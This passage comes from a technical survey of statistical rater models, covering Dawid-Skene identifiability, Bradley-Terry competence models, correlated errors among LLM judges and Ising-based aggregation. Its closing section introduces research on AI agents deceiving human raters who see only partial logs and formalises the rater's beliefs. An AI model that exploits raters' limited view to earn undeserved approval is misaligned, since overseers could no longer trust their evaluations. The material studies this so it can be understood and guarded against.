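Allman and colleagues show that three raters who choose among the same K labels satisfy Kruskal's condition for all confusion matrices except a set of measure zero. If each rater gives two classes the same distribution of answers, for example, the data determine only the classes' combined frequency. Estimation still requires a great many items when the matrices are close to an exception, and the analyst must know the number of classes in advance.

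With more than three raters, one can divide them into three teams and treat each team's combined answers as a single answer. For raters who answer only yes or no, Allman and colleagues find that

M ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

raters are enough in almost all cases, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Three classes thus require no more than five such raters. Four are too few, although counting unknowns suggests otherwise: there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent probabilities. As Allman and colleagues recount, the possible distributions have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many solutions fit.

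Zhang and colleagues use teams to give EM a reliable starting point. They divide the raters into three groups, average the answers in each group, and tabulate how often the groups' answers occur together, two and three at a time. A *spectral* method, which breaks such tables down into simple components, then recovers each group's average confusion matrix C_g. Comparing a rater's answers with those of another group gives the rater's own matrix, and EM refines the result. Their guarantee has four conditions:

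- Every class occurs, and every rater answers some items: d(k) > 0 and π_i > 0, where π_i is the chance that rater i labels an item.
- No class's column in a group's average matrix is a weighted sum of the others: C_g is invertible for all three groups.
- In each group, the right label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one: C_g(k, k) > C_g(c, k) for every c ≠ k.
- For any two classes k and k′, at least some raters answer differently: Σ_i π_i KL(A_i(·, k), A_i(·, k′)) > 0. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same.

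The third condition determines which label each estimated class corresponds to. It extends the better-than-chance assumption to many labels, and it applies to group averages, so individual raters may violate it. With enough raters and items, a single round of EM then gets every label right with high probability. The number of items required for this guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, though Zhang and colleagues say this requirement may be stricter than necessary. On their five real datasets, starting EM from spectral estimates or from majority vote gave error rates within about one percentage point of each other.

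### When pairs of raters are enough

Counting how often three raters give each combination of answers requires many items that all three have labelled. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore use only pairs. If R_ml is the table of how often raters m and l give each pair of answers, then

R_ml = A_m D A_lᵀ,

where D has the class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

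Without further assumptions, these pairwise tables don't determine the raters' accuracy, even when there are many raters. For example, the three programmers from before each approve half of the programs. If we no longer assume that half of the programs work, or that the programmers err equally often on working and faulty ones, the tables fit any share of working programs from 39% to 61%. At 61%, the first programmer never approves a faulty program but approves only 82% of the working ones. How often all three approve would determine the share, but this rate changes little, from 25.5% if half of the programs work to 24.4% if 61% do. Even using all eight combinations of answers, it takes about 1,050 programs to tell these two cases apart with a 5% chance of error.

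A specialist can close the gap. Suppose one rater never approves a faulty program. The programs this rater approves all work, so another rater's answers on them show directly how that rater treats working programs. Ibrahim and colleagues require that for every class k some rater, who shares items with the rater to be assessed, uses label k almost only when it is right:

P(X = k | Y = k) ≥ (1 − ε) Σ_j P(X = k | Y = j),

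where X is the specialist's answer, Y is the true label and ε is small. They also require each confusion matrix to be invertible and every class to occur. The analyst doesn't need to know who the specialists are. When a less selective rater uses a label, the items are a mixture of classes, and so are other raters' answers on them. The specialists' labels produce the extreme patterns that no mixture of the others can reproduce.

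With three or more classes, somewhat less selective raters are enough. Stack the confusion matrices of a group of raters into one tall matrix H, so that each row shows how likely one rater is to give one answer in each class. H is *sufficiently scattered* if sums of its rows with nonnegative weights cover every vector x that satisfies

Σ_k x_k ≥ √(K − 1) × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and if H also meets a technical condition on the boundary. In words, the rows must point in widely different directions, and some must come close to singling out one class. With two classes the formula covers every nonnegative vector, so exact specialists are still necessary.

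Ibrahim and colleagues prove that pairwise tables determine the model, up to the names of the classes, if two separate groups of raters are both sufficiently scattered. All confusion matrices must again be invertible, every rater in one group must share items with every rater in the other, and each remaining rater must share items with someone in either group. In *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Ibrahim and Fu (2021) call the need for two groups restrictive. They show that one set of near-specialists among all the raters is enough if the analyst has the table for every pair, including each rater paired with an independent copy of themselves. The analyst can't observe such a copy but can calculate its table from the rater's overlaps with two others.

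The pairwise method of Ibrahim and colleagues helps most when labels are scarce. In the experiment with four classes, when each machine classifier labelled only a fifth of the items, the pairwise method got 13% of the items wrong, compared with 20% for the majority vote and 44% for the three-group method followed by EM. On labels from people, its advantage over the three-group method was never more than about two and a half percentage points.

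### From labels to preferences

A comparison fits the Dawid-Skene model if the pair has a fixed right answer, as when one program passes its tests and the other fails. The pair is the item, and the labels are "first is better" and "second is better". The simple two-label case suits comparisons better than other labeling tasks because their order can be randomized. If a coin toss decides which program counts as the first, each label is equally likely to be correct. If a separate toss for each rater decides which program appears on the left, a bias toward the left side causes errors equally often in both directions. Three raters' agreement rates then give their accuracies, provided that the raters don't share errors, such as those caused by a common preference for tidy comments.

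Some pairs have no right answer that all raters would accept. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted the model to safety ratings and found that raters apparently recognised unsafe items 78 to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50 to 61%. The raters may have made many mistakes, or they may have had stricter standards of safety than the inferred labels reflect, but the model counts both as error.

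Even where a right answer exists, raters may err more often when the options are close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The Dawid-Skene model instead assumes a rater is equally likely to err on every pair with the same true label, however close the options are.

Ignoring differences in difficulty makes the model overestimate raters' accuracy, and more data do not reduce the error. Suppose that half of the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and the other half so close that everyone guesses. Each rater is right 75% of the time. Any two raters agree on 75% of the pairs, so the mean product is 0.5, the estimate of θ is 0.71, and the estimated accuracy is 85%. When three such raters are unanimous, the model assigns their answer a probability above 99%, but they are right only 90% of the time.

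Several models add item difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, let items differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate good raters from poor ones. GLAD, an older alternative described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each rater one number for ability and each item one for difficulty, but assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. Ibrahim and Fu point out that it is unclear whether models with item difficulty are identifiable.

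Sorting items into classes also loses information when quality is a matter of degree. Ahn (2026, *AGORA*) studies language models that rate texts on a scale and proves that, if quality is continuous, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene levels off as items are added, typically below the best attainable. Dawid-Skene also has many unknowns, with 20 free probabilities per rater on a five-point scale. With 50 news summaries, its scores correlated slightly less with human ratings than plain averages did (0.514 against 0.518), but with 1,600 they correlated more (0.561 against 0.543). A model that treats quality as continuous did better than both at either size.

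For preference data, the Dawid-Skene model estimates the probable winner of each pair but not the size of the reward gap. It also treats every pair as a separate question. If raters clearly favour A over B and B over C, the model does not use this to predict the winner between A and C, and its estimated winners can form a cycle.

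## Comparisons by raters who share a reward but differ in competence

To estimate raters' competence and the size of the reward gaps together, an analyst can give each rater s a separate competence β_s in the Bradley-Terry model and assume that all raters share the same rewards:

P(rater s picks i over j) = σ(β_s(r_i − r_j)).

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, compare programs A, B and C many times. Ana picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Ben's rates are 73% and 62%. Their log-odds are:

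| | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the model, each entry is the rater's β times the pair's reward gap, so the table has *rank one*, meaning its rows are multiples of each other. Dividing Ana's entry by Ben's in either column cancels the reward gap and leaves the ratio of their competences, which is 2. Dividing the entries within a row cancels β and shows that A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. For example, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the table, with β = 1 for Ana and β = 0.5 for Ben.

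If Ben's log-odds were 1 and −0.5 instead, no shared reward would fit, because the two βs would need the same sign in the first column and opposite signs in the second. With M raters and K options, a shared reward implies (M − 1)(K − 2) independent conditions of this kind, so this test requires at least two raters and three options.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove in general that if two sets of rewards and competences imply the same choice probabilities, then one set of rewards is a times the other plus b, and its competences are the other's divided by a, for some nonzero a. This follows from the result for a single rater because all raters share the rewards, so a and b must be the same for all of them. The proof needs at least two options with different rewards, because if all rewards were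 equal, either answer to every comparison would have probability one half whatever the raters' competence.

Data from more raters can therefore be used to estimate their relative competence and test whether they share a reward, but not to determine the reward's unit or sign. Xu and colleagues fix the zero point by making the rewards sum to zero, and the unit by making the product of the βs equal one. They fix the sign by requiring every β to be positive, which assumes that every rater tends to favour the better option.

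The raters' comparisons also have to overlap. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a chain of comparisons linking all the options is enough. But suppose Ana compares only A with B, and Ben only B with C. The first reward gap is twice the second, and Ana's β is twice Ben's, so their log-odds might be 2 and 0.5. An analyst who assumes equal competence would conclude that the first gap is four times the second. An analyst who allows for different competences can't infer the ratio at all, because any two positive gaps fit with suitable βs. If Ben also compares A with B, the ratio becomes identifiable.

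### Noisier judgments or flipped answers

An earlier model describes competence differently. In Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, a rater forms a Bradley-Terry preference and then reports it correctly with probability η and flips it otherwise:

P(i over j) = η σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η) σ(r_j − r_i).

With η = 1 the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, with η = 0.5 the answers are random, and with η = 0 they are all reversed. For η above 0.5, this is equivalent to the model in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, where the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise guesses. Setting q = 2η − 1 gives identical choice probabilities.

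Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, instead model the differences between raters as differences in noise. Rater s perceives option i's value as r_i + ε_i/β_s, where ε_i is random noise, and picks the option with the highest perceived value. The probability of picking i over j is then F(β_s(r_i − r_j)), where the curve F depends on the noise distribution. One kind of noise gives the logistic curve, and so the formula at the start of this section. Normally distributed noise gives the bell curve's cumulative distribution, as in the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. A negative β represents a rater who tries to reverse the ranking. Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT's flips don't come from noise in the perceived values, so it has no natural extension to raters who rank three or more options at once.

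The rank-one argument works for any known curve, because the analyst can convert each rate back into β_s times the gap. Choosing between the logistic and normal curves makes little difference. Given Ana's two rates and Ben's 73% for A over B, the logistic curve predicts that Ben picks B over C 62.2% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 62.6%. Telling the two curves apart with a 5% chance of error would take nearly 180,000 answers from Ben on that pair, even if the other three rates were known exactly.

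Crowd-BT also has a rank-one table, but its entries are choice rates minus one half, not log-odds. It predicts that Ben picks B over C 64.0% of the time, and about 8,000 answers would be enough to distinguish this from the 62.2% under the log-odds model. The two kinds of competence can therefore be told apart in principle, but seldom from the few dozen answers a typical crowd worker gives.

### One rater's flip rate

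Comparisons from a single rater can't separate β from the reward gaps. Flips seem easier to identify, because they change how the choice rates among three options relate to each other. Suppose a rater with η = 0.9 compares programs whose reward gaps are 1 (A over B) and 2 (B over C). The rater picks A over B 68.5% of the time, B over C 80.5% of the time and A over C 86.2% of the time. Without flips, the log-odds would add up, so the first two rates would imply 90.0% for A over C instead of 86.2%.

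The flip rate even has an exact formula. Let E be the rate at which the first option of a pair wins minus the rate at which it loses, so the three values here are 0.370, 0.609 and 0.724. Flips multiply each value by q = 2η − 1. If t is the value without flips, the logistic curve implies

t_AC = (t_AB + t_BC) / (1 + t_AB t_BC).

Substituting t = E/q and solving for q gives

q² = E_AB E_BC E_AC / (E_AB + E_BC − E_AC).

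In the example, q² is 0.64, so q is 0.8 or −0.8, and η is 0.9 or 0.1. Apart from the sign of q, the three rates determine both the flip rate and the reward gaps. The formula fails if any two programs have the same reward, because it then divides zero by zero. This matches a distinction Fang and colleagues draw for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models: a model can be *generically* identifiable, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible set, without being *strictly* identifiable, meaning that there are no exceptions.

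This result depends entirely on the logistic curve. A rater who never flips an answer but whose choice probabilities follow the curve 0.1 + 0.8σ(gap) would produce the same rates for any number of options. An analyst who fits the normal curve with flips to the three rates gets a flip rate of nearly 12% instead of 10%. If the curve can be any increasing one that treats the two options alike, the flip rate could be anything from zero to just under the rater's lowest error rate, 13.8%. The analyst could then tell from the rates that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B, but not by how much.

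### Estimates from AI judges and crowd workers

Xu and colleagues use the shared-reward model to rank language models, with other language models as judges. They collected comparisons of 45 candidate models by 18 judges. To test the method on a mixed pool, they kept only two judges of higher quality and six of lower quality. The estimated scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with reference scores when each judge had a separate β, and 0.83 when all judges counted equally. This comparison favours separate βs, because the reference scores came from fitting the model with separate βs to all the data. A fairer test used ten judges on data from Chatbot Arena and compared the results with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.996 with separate βs and 0.970 without.

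In the mixed pool, the estimated β was 3.51 for the judge kimi-k2-thinking-turbo and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose answers were close to random. Only the ratios of these estimates are meaningful. The eight judges' βs must multiply to one, so a β near zero raises the others. If the analyst removed the DeepSeek judge and the rewards kept their relative distances, the top judge's β would fall to about 2.3, even though its answers would be the same.

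The arbitrary unit also complicates comparisons of precision. On the Chatbot Arena data, the confidence intervals had an average width of 0.264 with separate βs and 0.278 with equal ones, which Xu and colleagues count as a gain. But the scores spanned 1.31 with separate βs and 1.93 with equal ones, so the intervals with separate βs were wider relative to the range of scores. In simulations, the 95% intervals of the model with separate βs contained the true score about 95% of the time, while those of the equal-β model missed it more often as data accumulated. The unit may also explain part of that failure, because the equal-β model measures rewards in a different unit from the simulated true scores.

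*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the model in which β can be negative, using two sets of answers from crowd workers. Its algorithm, BoRaEM, uses expectation-maximisation, the back-and-forth method that Dawid and Skene used. In the FaceAge data, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older in 250,249 comparisons. In the Passage data, 624 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read in 11,763 comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, based on the people's real ages and the texts' official reading levels.

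| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all workers equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Logistic model of Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling competence gains at most 0.2 percentage points on faces and 2 points on texts. The gain on faces may be small partly because the creators of the data had already used gold questions to remove careless workers. Another possible reason is that each worker gave few answers, about 61 on average for faces and 19 for texts. Even if every pair had a known reward gap of 1, estimating a β of 1 from 19 answers would leave a standard error of about 0.5. In simulations without adversaries and with only about four comparisons per worker, the plain Bradley-Terry model did better than the models with competence, which have more unknowns to estimate.

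The benefit is much larger when many workers are unreliable. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers to the FaceAge data until they made up 44% of the total. Some answered at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. BoRaEM and the two models of Jin and colleagues held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. The plain Bradley-Terry model deteriorated substantially.

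BoRaEM sets the mean of the rewards to zero and the mean of their squares to one, and rescales the βs to match. Shejole and colleagues write that this selects a unique solution, but it leaves the sign open, because the reversed rewards also have a mean of zero and the same squares. The algorithm starts with β = 0.8 for every worker, which favours the solution in which most workers are reliable. This assumption is reasonable with 44% added spammers. Another set of simulations spread β evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the workers were adversaries, and the crowd's answers alone could not determine which end of the ranking was the good one.

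### Ranking without a curve

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the curve and assume only that a true ranking exists and that every rater, on every pair, is more likely than not to pick the higher-ranked option. A rater may be right 90% of the time on one pair and 55% on the next, and the analyst need not know why. Their method, MASTER, searches for the ranking that agrees with the most answers.

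However, MASTER estimates neither reward gaps nor competences. It extends to several raters the earlier result that the answers determine only the order if one rater's β can take any positive value on each pair. The assumption also excludes adversaries and raters who guess. The method can still tolerate some of them, because if the pooled answers favour the better option on every pair, then with enough data the true ranking agrees with more answers than any other ranking does.

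In simulations with 500 options and 250,000 raters, each of whom compared one pair, Zhang and Chen measured the share of pairs that ended up in the wrong order:

| How the raters answer | Bradley-Terry | MASTER |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drawn at random between 55% and 95% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Lower accuracy between the top and bottom halves of the ranking than within them | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Bradley-Terry model holds | 1.75% | 3.0% |

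The second row is hardest for the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that options far apart in the ranking are easier to compare. Where that assumption holds, as in the third row, MASTER makes almost twice as many errors because it doesn't use the information in the error rates.

### Unique solutions and algorithms that find them

An algorithm may fail to find a solution even when it is proven to be the only one that fits the data. The search is difficult here because β and the rewards are multiplied together, so reversing the signs of every β and every reward gives a second solution that fits equally well. Halfway between the two solutions, all βs and rewards are zero, so every answer would be a coin toss, which fits the data badly. An algorithm that only accepts improvements in fit can't cross from one solution to the other, and there may also be local optima that fit worse than either.

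| Source | What unlimited data determine | What is known about the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Flip rates and rewards, up to a constant and the sign, if the curve is logistic and at least three rewards differ | No guarantee; the search starts from answers to gold questions |
| Jin and colleagues | Relative competences and rewards, up to unit, constant and sign, if the curve is known | Convergence from a start close enough to the truth |
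| Xu and colleagues | The same, with the sign settled by positive βs | The best-fitting values approach the truth as data grow, but nothing guarantees that the search finds them |
| Shejole and colleagues | The same as for Jin and colleagues | Convergence to a point where small changes no longer improve the fit |
| Zhang and Chen | The order of the options | No known fast method always finds the best ranking |

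The guarantee of Jin and colleagues holds only if their algorithm starts near the values the analyst wants to find. The algorithm alternates between finding the best rewards and finding the best βs, because each is a convex problem when the other parameters are held fixed, for both the logistic and the normal curve. The joint problem need not be convex.

Shejole and colleagues also prove that each step of BoRaEM comes close to the best possible step, but only under narrow conditions. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and βs between −1 and 1, so no worker picks any option over another more than 55% of the time. The proof also excludes any worker whose comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. The algorithm's good results on real data are therefore better evidence that it works than the proof.

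Zhang and Chen prove that any ranking that fits the answers at least as well as the true one has the same guarantee as the best-fitting ranking, so MASTER doesn't need to find the best fit. In their simulations, where the true ranking was known, a simple search that rearranged three neighbouring options at a time found such a ranking in more than 95% of runs.

### Poor judgment or weaker preferences

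Even a correct estimate of β can be interpreted in more than one way. Ben's β is half of Ana's. He may judge less reliably than she does, or he may judge just as well but care half as much about the differences between the programs. In the model of Jin and colleagues, a less reliable rater feels a value of r_i + ε_i/β_s for each option. Multiplying by β_s gives β_s r_i + ε_i, which describes a rater with ordinary noise and weaker preferences. Multiplying all felt values by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so these two kinds of rater make the same choices.

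Whether Ben judges less reliably than Ana or cares half as much doesn't affect the ranking of the programs, because the two raters share the same order and the same relative distances in both cases. It does affect whether to give Ben more time or training, which might improve his judgment but wouldn't make him care more. It also matters when his interests conflict with someone else's, because his stake in the decision is half as large as Ana's if he cares half as much, but may be as large as hers if he only judges poorly.

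Economists have studied this problem using the term *scale* for the role β plays in choice models. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) proposes a test for whether two groups differ in more than scale. For the traveller in the earlier example, the log-odds of picking a train rise by 0.1 for each minute saved and fall by 0.5 for each extra euro. For a second traveller the figures are 0.05 and 0.25, and for a third they are 0.05 and 0.5. The first two value a minute at 20 cents, so they may differ only in scale. The third values a minute at 10 cents and so has different tastes. The test checks whether one set of weights, multiplied by a different scale for each group, fits about as well as separate weights, which is the rank-one condition applied to attribute weights.

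A price therefore helps separate weak preferences from noise if money matters equally to everyone. The test shows that the third traveller cares less about time relative to money, but it can't show whether the second is careless or cares half as much about both.

Later models were meant to estimate variation in scale and variation in tastes separately by letting both vary randomly across people. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, argue that this doesn't work, because a difference in scale raises or lowers all of a person's weights together, and a model with correlated random weights already allows for that. When adding a random scale improves the fit, they attribute the gain to a more flexible distribution of weights, not to a successful measurement of scale.

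In their survey, Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways in which raters differ, and a low β can reflect any of them. Xu and colleagues warn that β measures how strongly a judge's choices follow the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is objectively right. Suppose other raters' answers have firmly established rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Ben prefers C to B, and his log-odds are 1 for A over B and −0.5 for B over C. If he answers equally often on both pairs, the best-fitting β for him is about 0.28, and the model treats his different taste as carelessness. Enough data would reveal the misfit, since a β of 0.28 implies that Ben picks B over C 57% of the time, but he does so only 38% of the time. Detecting it with a 5% chance of error takes about 70 answers from Ben on that one pair, more than the average FaceAge worker gave in total.

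## Errors that raters share

Raters can agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. The Dawid-Skene model rules out shared mistakes by assuming that raters' answers are independent given the true label. If that assumption fails because all raters make the same mistakes, the failure can't be detected from their answers.

Take the three programmers whose agreement rates implied accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Suppose they never run the code and judge only whether it looks correct. Half of the programs work, and looks match the truth 60% of the time, for working and faulty programs alike. The first programmer reads a program's looks correctly 90% of the time. This programmer is right about whether the program works after reading accurate looks correctly or misreading misleading ones, so the accuracy about the truth is

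0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

For the other two, the same calculation gives 56% and 54%, provided that everyone's misreadings are independent.

If the first two programmers made independent errors about the truth, they would agree on 51% of the programs. They agree on 74%, because both respond to how a program looks. A Dawid-Skene fit attributes the extra agreement to accuracy and still reports accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. It also fits the frequencies of all eight combinations of answers perfectly, since the programmers do err independently once we know how a program looks. The hidden label the model recovers is whether a program looks correct, not whether it works. When all three programmers approve a program, the model gives it a 99% chance of working, but the true figure is 60%, and adding more programmers of this kind wouldn't raise it.

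The raters would give the same answers whether looks always matched the truth or never did, so the first programmer's accuracy about the truth is only partially identifiable. It could be anything from 10% to 90%. If we assume that raters do better than chance, the range narrows to between 50% and 90%.

Comparisons have the same problem. If Ana and Ben both gave programs the same bonus for tidy comments, the model would include the bonus in the reward, as it does with a single rater. Their log-odds would still form a rank-one table, so they would pass the test for a shared reward.

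### How many votes a panel is worth

An analyst who has trusted labels can measure how far errors overlap. Suppose two judges each err on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, both would err on 9% of items. If both err on 17%, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38.

The *effective number of votes* translates such correlations into a number of independent judges. If k judges have equally variable errors with variance v, and each pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

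(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. When the correlations differ between pairs, analysts put in their average. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so at an average correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

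Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently.

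Items that are hard for everyone also produce shared errors, so Kohli ran the simulation separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with ten levels instead of three. Measuring difficulty by annotator disagreement may miss items that are easy for people and hard for language models.

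Using models from different companies didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Dawid-Skene didn't fix the problem either. It lowered accuracy on the main data set from 72.0% to 70.7%, and its best result, on another data set, closed a tenth of the gap. The panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, so the result extends to preference data.

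Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 5.8 votes on the main data set, but this comparison favours people. Because the reference answers come from the annotators' majority, a mistake that most of them share doesn't count as an error, and a judge who avoids it is marked wrong. When all nine models missed the reference answer, about half the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too often. The models may share a blind spot, or they may have a different idea of what counts as a contradiction.

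Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied preference data directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two different prompts each. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, the judges' average error correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93% of a subset of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

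Treating correlated votes as separate observations can change the conclusion of a study. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges significantly favoured the responses that the reference labels prefer. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair as one observation. For pairs about staying on topic, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of the draws and the second in 52%. In 28% of the draws, only the first test found one. For pairs about mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed.

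The effective number of votes is a poor guide to how often the majority is right. The three strong models had 1.4 effective votes and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while eleven judges of mixed strength had 3.8 effective votes and their majority was right 91.5% of the time. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation, and three accurate judges can do better than eleven weaker ones even if they seldom correct each other.

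An average correlation can also hide the pattern of shared errors. Suppose ten judges form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.4 within each group and −0.2 between the groups. The average over all pairs is 0.07, and the formula gives 6.3 votes, even though the judges within each group share many errors. Hossain and colleagues produced a similar effect by reversing reference labels that disagreed with the choices of judges strongly biased towards one position on the screen. When they reversed 20% of the labels, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The experiment does not show how often this happens.

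All of these figures depend on the trusted labels. If an analyst labels each program by running it, the errors of the three programmers who judge by looks have an average correlation of 0.34, so the programmers are worth 1.8 independent votes. If the trusted labels come from an expert who also judges by looks and reads them perfectly, the measured correlation is zero and the programmers appear to be worth three independent votes.

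### Modelling the dependence

Instead of assuming independence, one can include the dependence in the rater model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use the *Ising model*, which physicists devised to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Let J_j be 1 if judge j approves an item and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the true label, also 1 or 0. Then

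P(J | Y = y) ∝ exp( Σ_j h_j(y) J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk(y) J_j J_k ).

The field h_j(y) measures judge j's tendency to approve items with label y. The coupling W_jk(y) measures how strongly the approvals of judges j and k are associated beyond what the label explains. A coupling of 2 means that judge k's approval multiplies the odds that judge j approves by e², or about 7. If all couplings are zero, the judges are independent given the label, and the model reduces to Dawid-Skene with two labels.

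By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the true label is 1 are

constant + Σ_j [h_j(1) − h_j(0)] J_j + Σ_{j<k} [W_jk(1) − W_jk(0)] J_j J_k.

If the couplings are the same for both labels, the last sum is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote, though the weights still differ from those under independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which judges 2 and 3 approve an item and judge 1 rejects it. Multiplying the judges' individual probabilities gives label 1 a 97% chance, but the correct figure is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never approve the same item when its label is 1. The example is extreme, since two of its judges usually give the wrong label.

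If the couplings depend on the label, the pattern of agreement is evidence about the label. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. In their construction, nearly all the judges vote alike on items with label 1, usually for the right label but sometimes for the wrong one. They agree less on items with label 0. A rule that considers only how lopsided the vote is, not which label won, becomes almost always right as judges are added.

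They also compared the methods on three tasks with six language models as judges. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Method | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate couplings for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

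These gains count against Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't overcome correlated errors, because Kohli didn't test this kind of model. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the method's settings by hand to maximize performance, so the table may overstate how well it works when there are no labels to check against.

An analyst who had the true labels could estimate the fields and couplings from the votes on items of each kind. Without the labels, the analyst again has to use expectation-maximisation, and different explanations of the dependence may fit equally well. Suppose that half of the programs work, that each of four judges errs equally often on working and faulty ones, that judges 1 and 2 agree on 90% of programs, and that every other pair agrees on 68%. One explanation is that all four judges are 80% accurate, and judges 1 and 2 share errors. Another is that judges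 1 and 2 are 95% accurate and err independently, while judges 3 and 4 are 70% accurate and share errors. Both explanations are Ising models with a single coupling, and they can give all 16 combinations of votes exactly the same probabilities. But if judges 1 and 2 approve a program and judges 3 and 4 reject it, the chance that it works is 24% under the first explanation and 99% under the second.

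More judges give more information. With six judges and separate couplings for each label, there are 43 unknowns and 63 independent probabilities, so counting doesn't rule out a unique solution, though it doesn't guarantee one. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open the conditions under which the learned parameters lead to the right decisions.

Even a unique solution would only divide the items into two classes, and the analyst must still assume that these are "right" and "wrong". In the example of the programmers who judge by looks, an Ising model fits perfectly with looks as the hidden label and all couplings at zero. Letting the couplings depend on the label makes this assumption more demanding, because the classes might then separate items by whether judges tend to vote alike.

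### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often share errors because they all see the same incomplete record. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands, but the rater sees only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who makes reasonable comparisons but has to guess what the log leaves out.

Let s be the full sequence of states in a run, G(s) its return, and o what the rater observes. The rater's belief B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater values an observation at its expected return,

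(B·G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s),

and picks o over o′ with probability σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]). If the rater sees everything, this is the usual rater model for trajectories.

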